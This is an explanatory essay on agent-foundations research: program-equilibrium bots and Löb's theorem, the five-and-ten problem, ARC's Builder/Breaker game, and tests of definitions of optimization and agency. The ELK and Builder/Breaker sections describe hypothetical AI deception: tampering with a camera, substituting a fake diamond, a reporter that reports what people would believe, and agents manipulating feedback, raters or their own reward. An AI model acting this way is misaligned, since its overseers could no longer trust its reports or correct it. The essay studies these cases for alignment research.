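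Barasz and colleagues answer the worry that exploiting CooperateBot is unkind by jokingly comparing it to a cold virus. A virus could mutate to make you sicker but almost certainly won't, so it is technically a CooperateBot, and cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting your friends. They add that if you cared about the other player as much as you care about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

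No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because anyone can write an opponent that rewards or punishes arbitrary features of another program. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues think that programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but have no precise criterion for excluding them. They also warn that real players can't exchange their source code with perfect reliability, and they claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

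### Putting the limits back

The proofs about FairBot assume that it can search as long as it needs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) removes this assumption by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited time and memory. LessWrong's entry on a *large computer*, meaning a finite but impractically big one, uses Critch's theorem as an example and notes that replacing infinite resources with finite ones sometimes gives new insight, especially when a problem refers to itself.

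Critch and his co-authors later studied programs that look only at proofs of up to $k$ characters. DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") is a version of FairBot with this limit, and CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") is its reverse. The size of $k$ can change what a program does. Against DefectBot, CUPOD cooperates if $k$ is 10, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. If $k$ is a billion (about 200,000 pages), CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

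For large enough $k$, two CUPODs defect against each other, though it seems that they should cooperate. Proving that one defects seems to require showing that it finds a proof that the other defects, which in turn depends on another proof, and so on without end. A search limited to $k$ characters should then find nothing, in which case CUPOD cooperates. But self-reference lets a short proof replace the endless chain. By the same reasoning, two DUPOCs cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two DUPOCs would do, and after about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed wrong.

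This also explains why two FairBots don't defect against each other. A FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, so a self-fulfilling proof can only lead to cooperation. CUPOD cooperates by default and never exploits its opponents, but it needs a proof to defect, so a self-fulfilling proof leads to defection.

Searching all possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the order doesn't affect the theorem, and if programmers put the right proof at the start of the list, two DUPOCs would cooperate in a fraction of a second. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary home computer could run such a game with existing proof software, but nobody had done it. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

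Researchers still use the result to study programs that read each other's code before acting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem in an appendix to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium, meaning that neither designer could do better by switching to another program. Against FairBot, a program that defects gets 1, because FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. A program that cooperates gets at most 2, which is what another FairBot gets.

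### An ordinary iteration

Finished examples like the five-and-ten problem and FairBot make the work look tidier than it is. Jeremy Gillen, who joined Kwa's team in May 2023, gives a more typical account in the dialogue with Bird Concept and colleagues. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal means, a problem close to Soares's question about diamond.

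Gillen started with an agent whose model of the world is a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are separate programs, but different versions of a Bayes net can share variables. The agent can therefore replace one part of its model with a more detailed version without changing the part that defines its goal. Gillen says this works "kinda, sometimes".

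His teammate Peter Barnett then pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. Suppose $10 is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and the agent can pay $1 to look inside them before choosing one. If it decides now which box to choose, it expects to get $5, or $4 if it also pays to look. Looking is worth the $1 only if the agent expects to then choose the box with the money, which would leave it with $9. So to plan to look, it has to predict that its choice will depend on what it sees.

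The team worked through several examples like this, changing the model until it seemed workable. This led directly to the problem of an agent that has to model its own future planning. This is hard because the future planner is about as complicated as the present one and may know things the present one can't predict. Gillen says he came to understand and respect existing work on logical induction and on Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about another agent whose exact decisions it can't predict. His team had unintentionally run into part of the motivation for that work.

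Each round followed roughly the same course. The team began with a vague confusion, built a basic model that addressed only that confusion, made the model more concrete, noticed what it couldn't do, and changed it. Most versions had worlds small enough to program, but the team mainly worked on paper. Gillen found that potential problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he tried to do so in a tiny, very concrete version. Building that version was the hardest part, because it had to be simple enough to work through by hand and still capture the intuition he cared about. He thinks knowing more toy problems in advance would have helped.

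The work produced no insights that were new to other people, and it left many of the problems unsolved. It is still decent evidence for the method as a way to learn, because the team reached a known research problem, modelling one's own future planning, from a different starting point. This suggests that the problem doesn't depend on how earlier researchers set it up.

### How a toy problem misleads

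A toy problem can name the difficult part without explaining how to calculate it. *unbounded analysis* gives the example of a philosopher who says that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and represents this goodness with a Greek letter. The paper might look rigorous, but a programmer who tried to implement it would get stuck on calculating the goodness of a move. A theorist makes the same mistake by taking an agent like AIXI, which can't model dropping an anvil on its own head, and adding a term for "the value of any effects on the agent's own hardware" without explaining how to calculate it. A theorist can find the unsolved part by sketching the whole program, assuming unlimited computing power, and seeing which line they can't write.

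Theorists can also accidentally simplify away the difficulty they meant to study. Suppose we want to know how an agent could approve the design of a successor. If we let the agent simulate the successor exactly, it would have to be bigger than the successor, and the question of how to trust something without predicting its every move would disappear. The warning sign is that the solution comes too easily and the original question remains as puzzling as before. In such cases, *unbounded analysis* recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed and adding it as a requirement. Here, the requirement is that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

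Some proposed solutions to the five-and-ten problem have this flaw. One version, which came up in a discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, removes the agent's code from its proof system's axioms. The spurious proof then fails, because the system can't show that finding the proof would make the agent take the five. But as one participant observed, this brings back the clean barrier between the agent and its world. The agent now knows less about itself, and its self-knowledge was the reason for studying the problem.

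A third danger is that a result may depend on an arbitrary detail. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having their agent take the ten by default and require a proof to take the five. If it needed a proof to take the ten instead, the same kind of reasoning would lead it to take the ten. A critic in the discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes a similar complaint about a simplified version in which the agent looks for only one statement, $P$. The critic objects that this agent is no longer trying to maximize anything, so it isn't very interesting that it takes the five.

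We can test this by changing the agent so that it accepts any proof about what its actions lead to and then takes the better action. The outcome now depends on the order in which it searches. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because there is a short proof from the world's code that taking the ten pays 10. But Slepnev points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that we can add a long, pointless calculation to the part of the world's program that pays 10. The proof from the world's code then has to work through this calculation and becomes longer. The spurious proof can skip it and stays about the same length, so the agent may find it first. If the long calculation ends by paying 0 instead, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof, so even a correct choice doesn't show that the agent reasoned well.

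Slepnev also constructed an agent that acts on any valid proof another program gives it, and showed that a malicious program can give it a valid proof that the worse action is best. The criticism is right that the agent's choice of bill depends on how we write the program. But changing these details doesn't remove the deeper difficulty that a valid proof can be a bad reason to act.

It also helps to move the problem into a different setting, such as one where the agent is slightly unsure of its own actions. This tests whether the trouble comes from the certainty of logic. Demski and Garrabrant think that adding uncertainty often fails to solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give the agent bad reasons for its choices. For example, an agent might almost always turn left and believe that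 it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left.

Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one does. This gives it experience of taking the ten-dollar bill, but the experience can mislead it elsewhere. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an interviewer for a security guard job can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might profit from a rare, random theft, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and might not think it worth punishing. If the applicant learned from this to steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in the code and hire someone else.

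By contrast, FairBot can still cooperate with a copy of itself when its choices are probabilistic. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. When two of these programs meet and can search for long enough, the probability that both cooperate is at least $2q - 1$, which is 90% if $q$ is 95%.

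## Testing definitions of optimization and agency against cases

The toy problems assume that their small programs are agents. To work out what makes something an agent, or what makes a process optimization, researchers propose definitions and test them on cases. Some do this as a game with two roles, one proposing a definition and the other looking for a counterexample.

### Builder and Breaker

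The game comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose video looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. Since the AI predicted the false video correctly, it must have worked out somehow that the video would be false. ARC wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions about what the AI has worked out.

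A round of the game has four steps:

1. The Builder proposes a training method. For example, train the reporter on easy situations, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones.
2. The Breaker describes a test case in which the method might fail. Suppose the AI and the people both reason with Bayes nets, the diagrams of linked variables that Gillen used, but the two nets have different variables.
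3. The Builder describes what the reporter should do in that case, which is to translate the AI's variables into the human ones.
4. The Breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. This one works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy situations people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and training can't distinguish between them. Their answers differ only when people have been fooled.

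ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, so the Breaker's test case only has to be possible. The Breaker doesn't need to show that real AI systems use Bayes nets. If the Builder finds a method that survives the test case, the Breaker adds complications. Christiano and colleagues are aiming for a method to which they can't find a counterexample despite trying hard.

Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* adapts the game to unclear concepts. It treats the game as cooperative, since both players want to map the possible proposals and each guards against a different kind of mistake. The Breaker should therefore look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. For example, any feedback we give an agent in training fits both the lesson we intended and the lesson "get good feedback", so the agent may learn to manipulate the feedback. The Builder could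 also let people rate imagined situations, including one in which the agent tampers with its own reward. But the agent might then manipulate the raters, so the same objection applies to the new proposal because it doesn't depend on the details of the first.

The Breaker claims only that the feedback doesn't rule out trained agents manipulating it. Demski says that people often mistake this objection for a prediction that the agents will do so.

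Plans and objections start out informal and become more technical. Demski regards a fiddly technical objection as a good sign, because a Breaker who thought the whole idea hopeless should have found a simpler counterexample. The players turn to deconfusion when they both keep getting stuck on the same words, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs".

### Does the game lead to contorted answers?

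Alex Turner, who worked on the definition of power-seeking, objected in the discussion of Demski's post that the game pushes researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose we reward an agent for approaching diamonds, and the Breaker replies that it might learn to care about the reward signal instead. Turner conjectures that a network first trained only to predict and imitate data won't start with a detailed model of its own training. The first rewards might then strengthen its concept of a diamond, and that concept would shape what it learns later. He accepts that he may be wrong, but he would respond to the Breaker by running experiments to find out when a network models its training process. He often sees people conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work and turn to complicated schemes, when a little research might have resolved the doubt.

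Demski replied that the Builder can answer a counterexample with this argument or with an experiment. He thinks a counterexample only makes a proposal look less promising, and that researchers should return to the proposal if the alternatives look worse. The game also doesn't have to be about the worst case. If a plan needs at least one of several coins to land heads, "they all land tails" is a worrying counterexample with ten coins, where the chance is 1 in 1,024, but not with billions of coins.

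Turner agreed that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not its ideal form. He and Demski still disagree about how much we can learn about far more capable systems from experiments on today's. Demski doubts that we can learn what those systems will be like by studying only current ones.

Turner's objection has less force in one respect when the proposal is a definition, because a bottle cap that breaks a definition is not a speculative danger whose likelihood someone has to estimate. But definitions can also become contorted if the Builder adds a clause for every counterexample and ends up with a list of exceptions.

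### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how much optimization went into an outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. If $x$ is the outcome that happened,

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}$$

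If 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as what happened, the measure of optimization is 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Each extra bit means that the share of outcomes at least this good is half as large. When some outcomes are more likely than others, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes at least this good instead of counting them. The measure then reflects how unlikely chance alone was to do as well.

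The amount of optimization depends on whose ranking of outcomes we use. Suppose 30 coin flips land in some jumbled order. If a mind had wanted exactly that order, it would have achieved 30 bits of optimization, a result with odds of about one in a billion. Yudkowsky answers that we should posit a mind only if saying what it wants, and how good it is at getting it, shortens our description of what happens by more than the length of that added information. Naming the wanted order takes 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, so positing a mind saves nothing. A coin that always lands heads also fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already shorter than any description of the coin's wishes. Yudkowsky presents the test as a criterion for when to take Dennett's intentional stance.

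The baseline, meaning what would have happened without any optimization, is harder to pin down. A win at chess is extremely improbable if the baseline is random legal moves, but ordinary if it is the play of a decent club player. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to set the baseline at whatever they could do without noticeable effort, so a machine that does worse seems to them to have no intelligence. The total also depends on how we count successes. We could count Deep Blue as one success for its programmers, or count every game it won. Yudkowsky thinks we can't calculate exact figures for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal to aim at.

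One reader pointed out that an outcome can score well on this measure and still be evidence against an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we find an outcome worth 10 bits. The outcome is evidence that there is no optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

### A bottle cap and a liver

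Someone might train a program to score well on a task without realizing that the program itself has learned to optimize for something slightly different. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan hopes for a definition of optimization that would let us discover this by examining the code before we run it.

Filan attacks a family of definitions that he says includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water would then be optimizing the amount of water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object, made by somebody who wanted the water to stay in. Filan credits Demski with the example.

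Yudkowsky can reply that the bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more briefly than an account of its aims would. Filan is uncomfortable with this reply. He thinks an optimizer that falls short in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if we could predict all of its failures from its source code. His other counterexample, his own liver, is meant to block the reply because a liver is hard to describe. Without his liver he would die and earn no money, and given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it would be absurd to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

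One repair readers suggested was to call the cap and the liver products of optimizers (a factory and evolution), and to define such products by the same comparison with their absence. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be the product of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader proposed that a liver affects money only through health, and so should be called a health optimizer. This needs a rule for when to stop moving to more immediate effects, or we would end up calling everything an optimizer of its own exact physical effects. A third suggestion was to require a sense of how things stand, at least two possible actions, and a link between the sensing and the actions. The cap fails this test because it senses nothing, and the liver fails as an optimizer of money because it senses blood but not a bank balance. The test gives no clear answer for bubbles in boiling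 water, which move towards lower pressure, and the reader who suggested it accepted this.

Filan later found that the definition can also exclude real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* he imagines playing Go well, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Because Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, the definition implies that he isn't optimizing for a win, though he is thinking hard about how to get one. A commenter replied that someone who only wanted his side to win should let Shin play, so Filan does fall short of that goal. But Filan's player doesn't know that Shin is there, and the commenter concedes that a good definition has to allow for an agent's mistakes.

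### Flint's definition

Filan's readers also suggested varying the surroundings. An ordinary bottle cap comes off with a twist, while a superintelligent one with its own manufacturing equipment would stay on the bottle whatever anybody tried. Alex Flint based a definition on a similar idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020).

Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. He calls the starting set the basin of attraction. A building site with its workers is an example. If we knock down a wall at night, the workers rebuild it and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion aren't an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they come to rest.

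He gives a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with the guess $x = 1$ and repeatedly adjusts it to make $(x^2 - 2)^2$ smaller:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Most programs break if somebody overwrites a variable while they are running. Flint's program for computing the square root of 2, which is only a few lines long, still arrives at 1.41421356 if we change $x$ to 3 halfway through. Flint writes that it does so from every number the computer can store, which isn't right. From −1 it settles on −1.414, where the quantity it minimizes is just as small. At 0 the adjustment is zero, so it stops there. From 30 each step overshoots by more than the last, and the numbers grow without limit. The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin is smaller than Flint claimed.

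Flint's definition differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. Yudkowsky considers how improbable the final result is, while Flint considers whether the system would still get there after a disturbance. Flint also examines the whole system without first dividing it into an optimizer and the thing it works on, which suits embedded agents. He treats that division as a matter of degree. A robot moving a vase divides fairly cleanly, but a tree doesn't, because no part of it grows the rest. He also defines *retargetability*, which means that a tiny change to the system would give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley.

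### Seven cases

The table compares four definitions. Under the one in the last column, from Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through options for ones that score well on an objective it represents. That paper also uses the bottle cap example. A tick means that the definition agrees with ordinary judgement, a cross means that it disagrees, and a blank means that ordinary judgement is unsettled. Flint gives his own verdicts on the ball, the cap, the liver and the tree, and most of the other entries come from applying the definitions.

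| Case and supposed aim | Ordinary judgement | Yudkowsky, with the shorter-description condition | Higher than without the system | Flint | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl: reach the bottom | no | no ✓ | yes ✗ | yes, weakly ✗ | no ✓ |
| Bottle cap: keep the water in | no | no ✓ | yes ✗ | no ✓ | no ✓ |
| Liver: raise the owner's bank balance | no | yes, if Filan is right ✗ | yes ✗ | no answer for a part | no ✓ |
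| Thermostat: keep the room warm | unsettled | no | yes | yes, weakly | no |
| Tree: grow to full size | unsettled | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chess program: win | yes | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | yes, against weaker players ✓ | yes ✓ |
| Lookup table copying the chess program: win | unsettled | yes | yes | yes, if it covers every position | no |

The "higher than without the system" definition gives "yes" in every row, so it doesn't distinguish between the cases. The internal search definition has no crosses, but this is partly because it gives "no" in all the unsettled rows. Whether Yudkowsky's definition gives "yes" for the chess program depends on the observer. Someone who has the code and can compute each move can predict the moves without mentioning winning, and Filan finds it odd that the program should stop being an optimizer for that person.

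Flint doesn't count a bottle cap as a case of optimization because the water starts in the target set and merely stays there. The cap would still fail if we widened the starting set to include water anywhere in the room, because water outside the bottle doesn't go back in. A cap that let water molecules in but never out would slowly collect them all, and Flint's definition would then rightly apply.

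Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. He treats a person trying to get rich, together with the economy, as an optimizing system, and the liver as a part that system needs. To Flint, asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This resolves the puzzle about livers but doesn't address Filan's original worry, which was whether one part of a larger system, a trained program, is doing the optimizing.

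### When to change the judgement

A cross in the table may count against the definition or against the judgement. In the ball's case, the judgement is a good candidate for revision. Flint describes a robot in the valley that aims to get the ball to the bottom and can lift it over a barrier. Between the plain ball and the ball with a very capable robot, we can imagine a series of systems that cope with more and more obstacles, and optimization doesn't suddenly begin at any point in the series. It therefore seems reasonable to change our answer for the plain ball from "no" to "hardly at all". We wanted to say "no" because we were looking for a mind. Dedekind's definition of infinity similarly required people to give up the idea that a part must be smaller than the whole.

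Changing our minds about the liver would be a mistake, because calling it an optimizer of its owner's bank balance leads to false predictions. We would expect it to do something useful when she loses her job, but it goes on processing her blood as before. Calling the ball a very weak optimizer doesn't lead to false predictions.

Some verdicts depend on choices that Flint's definition leaves to us. He says a satellite isn't an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A reader noted that air resistance eventually brings low satellites down, so for the target "wreckage on the ground" a satellite behaves much like the ball. The target set must also be small, but Flint doesn't say how small. The universe drifts towards disorder, and since nearly all its possible configurations are disordered, he counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system at best. The definition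 leaves open who picks the target, a problem similar to that of who supplies the ranking in Yudkowsky's measure.

### Behaviour or structure

The lookup table distinguishes definitions based on behaviour from those based on internal structure. Imagine a table that lists every possible chess position with the move a chess program would make in it. The table would be too large to build, but it would play exactly like the program. A definition based only on behaviour must therefore treat the two alike, while one based on structure can distinguish them because the program weighs up its moves and the table doesn't.

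The argument for defining optimization by behaviour is that an opponent loses just as badly to a lookup table as to a program that searches for moves. The argument for defining it by structure is that all the work of choosing moves happened before the game, when somebody filled in the table. Readers of Yudkowsky's post had a similar argument about checkers, which a program can now play perfectly. One argued that playing checkers therefore takes no optimization, and others replied that the solution still had to be found.

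Retargetability distinguishes a chess program that scores positions from a lookup table that plays the same moves. If we reverse one sign in the program's scoring, it will try to lose, but to make the table do the same we would have to rewrite nearly every entry. People who define optimization by behavior and people who define it by internal structure can both accept this test, because it concerns how a system behaves after an internal change. Retargetability also matters in practice, since a small accident could give a bad aim to a system whose aim is easy to change.

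Filan defends defining agency by structure, calling it "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". We would like to recognize an optimizer that might be dangerous without running it. ARC's two reporters are another reason to look at structure, because they behave identically in training and differ only internally. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that outside circumstances can stop a system from doing what it otherwise could. A brain whose body can't carry out its intentions is no less capable of agency, though an observer would see little sign of it.

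One of Filan's critics argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers who don't understand the mechanism. He said bacteria seem to us to be optimizing, and bubbles don't, because we know how bubbles work. Filan answered that he fully understands a program that runs the UCB algorithm, a standard method for choosing among gambles with unknown payoffs, and it still seems to him to be optimizing.

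The right internal structure for defining optimization is hard to find. Filan later wrote in a review of his own post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that avoids his counterexamples and can be checked from a system's mechanism. The meaning of "searches internally" is clear for a chess program written by hand, but nobody has said exactly what a search would look like among the millions of numbers in a trained network. A definition by structure also risks describing only the designs we know. A tree, for example, grows to full size around many obstacles without searching.

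*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) illustrates that risk. Its definition requires an agent to be able to treat some limits as absolute, rather than weigh them against everything else on a single scale. Systems built on optimization have only the single scale, so the definition excludes them all, however they behave. A Breaker might propose a trader who puts a price on everything, since most of us would call her an agent. A defender of the definition could reply that she still has the capacity to refuse, even if she never uses it. But then the definition depends on a claim about her internal workings that her behaviour doesn't reveal.

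### The thermostat in recent definitions

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* notes that "agent" has no commonly accepted formal definition, and new proposals have kept appearing in 2025 and 2026. Several use the thermostat as a test case but treat it quite differently.

- *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from four conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues published in 2009. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of the goal. Whether a thermostat meets them depends on where we draw the boundary and what we take the goal to be. The paper concludes that agency exists only relative to a chosen frame of reference, and expects this to hold for other definitions too.
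- *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) restricts the word to systems that deliberate. It acknowledges a broader sense that covers thermostats and cells, and sets it aside as metaphorical.
- *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for agenthood and applies it to seven systems. The thermostat fails. Its set temperature is a very small mandate, but it only compares that number with the current temperature and doesn't assess whether anything matters. The paper classes it as a "delegated system" and not a delegated agent.

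*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* also excludes the thermostat, on the grounds that most people wouldn't call it a true agent and that it merely reacts. These papers use the same example for different purposes. The thermostat can test a definition if we have already decided that it isn't an agent. But most people are probably unsure once they have heard Dennett's side, and in that case excluding the thermostat doesn't support a definition. The frame-dependent account explains why people disagree, but it has the same weakness as Flint's targets, because almost anything might count as an agent in some frame unless something limits which frames are reasonable.

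*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) points out a conflict between two older ideas, that an agent's behaviour can't be compressed into a simple rule and that an agent is an optimizer. A perfect optimizer is predictable, so under the first idea it isn't an agent. The paper responds that predicting an agent requires its whole past experience as well as the formula it follows. A fair coin is a separate problem for the first idea, because its flips can't be compressed and nobody thinks it is an agent.

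*A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment* looks for what existing definitions have in common. It finds a loop between a system and its surroundings, in which each keeps surprising the other while still carrying information about it. The loop's own activity keeps it running. The post would accept a rival definition that covers everything without this feature as a counterexample. A Breaker would also want to test the account against ordinary objects, since definitions can share a feature because their inventors had the same examples in mind. An object that the account puts in the wrong category would be just as damaging as a rival theory.

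### At least three uses

John Wentworth, who also works on the foundations of agency, recommended in a discussion with Shimi considering one use of the concept at a time, because the constraints on a definition are easiest to notice in a specific use. The next step is to see what each constraint looks like in the other uses, and then to look for a single definition that serves them all. He compares the process to triangulation and doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three uses. The uses should feel as different from one another as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing.

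The definitions in the table fit this description, since each was meant for a different use. Yudkowsky wanted to infer a mind from its results, Filan wanted to inspect a program before running it, and Flint wanted to describe systems, such as trees and embedded agents, that don't divide into an agent and a world.

Each definition falls short when tested against the requirements behind the others. Yudkowsky's number can be calculated only from a finished outcome, so it does not help Filan. Flint's basin can sometimes be worked out from the code, as with the square root program, but he gives no single number for comparing a ball with a chess champion. Looking for a search inside a system requires first deciding where the system's boundary is, which Flint was trying to avoid. A better definition would have to let us identify optimization from the mechanism, measure it by degree, and do both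 without assuming a boundary. Meeting these requirements is a more useful goal than fitting one more odd case.

Wentworth looks for "true names", concepts that still work when something optimizes hard against them. A definition could pass all seven rows of the table and fail this test if a capable system found an outcome that fits the formula but not the idea. Demski thinks the standard is a little too strict. He points to quantilizers, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary actions instead of always taking the best one. The guarantee that a quantilizer will avoid catastrophe fails under too much optimization, but the theory defines precisely how much is too much. Demski thinks a description only needs to be robust enough for the plan that relies on it.

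## Checking definitions with small computations

The verdicts on the seven cases came from argument, which is easy to get wrong. Researchers can also turn a definition into a calculation and run it on a system small enough to understand completely. For example, trying Flint's square-root program from a few more starting numbers was enough to correct his claim about its basin.

A small calculation shows whether the definition can be computed at all, which is doubtful if it refers to every possible outcome or every computable world. It also shows whether cases that seem different get different scores. Sometimes the result is unexpected, and the researchers have to decide whether the definition or their intuition was wrong.

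### A goal or a mechanism?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a rule that says what to do in each situation. As an *agent*, it has a goal and usually makes the best move towards it. Starting from even odds, they work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each description:

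$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenters choose. An agent's only possible goals are the four balloons. A device's move can depend on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons) and on its last move. That makes 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible rules.

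The right rule or goal is unknown, so the calculation averages over all of them. For devices, this gives each move a probability of 1/4 the first time the triangle meets a situation. If it has met the situation $n$ times and always made the same move, the probability of that move is $(n+1)/(n+4)$, which is 2/5 after one time and 2/3 after five. The device description therefore predicts well when the triangle keeps making the same move in the same situation. The agent description predicts well when nearly every move brings the triangle closer to one balloon, even in situations it hasn't met before.

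The table gives the results as minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A lower number means a better explanation, and a gap of 2.3 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about ten.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
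| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

The triangle that switches goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the same path scores 92.1 as an agent, far worse than its 64.5 as a device, so the triangle would be classified as a device.

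The random path shows a gap in the method. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The 92% therefore means only that "device" is the better of two poor explanations. Including pure chance as a third option would have shown this.

The same approach explains why people disagree about thermostats. "If it's colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. Orseau and colleagues think the intentional stance is very well suited to AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that picks a move without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network would not count as an agent under a definition that requires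 an internal search.

The verdicts also depend on the list of goals. One of the paths follows the walls, and the calculation classes the triangle as a device that turns when it meets a wall. The list didn't include avoiding walls, a goal that might also seem to fit this path.

Listing every possible goal causes a different problem. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that includes every computable device and every computable goal, with shorter programs given more weight, as in AIXI. But a device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing the system as an agent can never shorten the description by more than the length of the planner. They also consider penalizing devices that take a long time to compute. This penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggest counteracting this bias by counting the length of a goal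 twice, but they don't derive the factor of two.

### Changing the world to see whether the system adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method that considers only what a system actually does, like that of Orseau and colleagues, may class a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They also object that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it.

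"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it will probably change its prices if it finds out that customers have become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block the flow of water through a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

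Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese is

$$\text{going right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

$$\text{going left: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

so the mouse goes right. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials. The two numbers swap, and the mouse goes left. It also goes left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side. Since the mouse's policy responds to both changes, it is a candidate for an agent.

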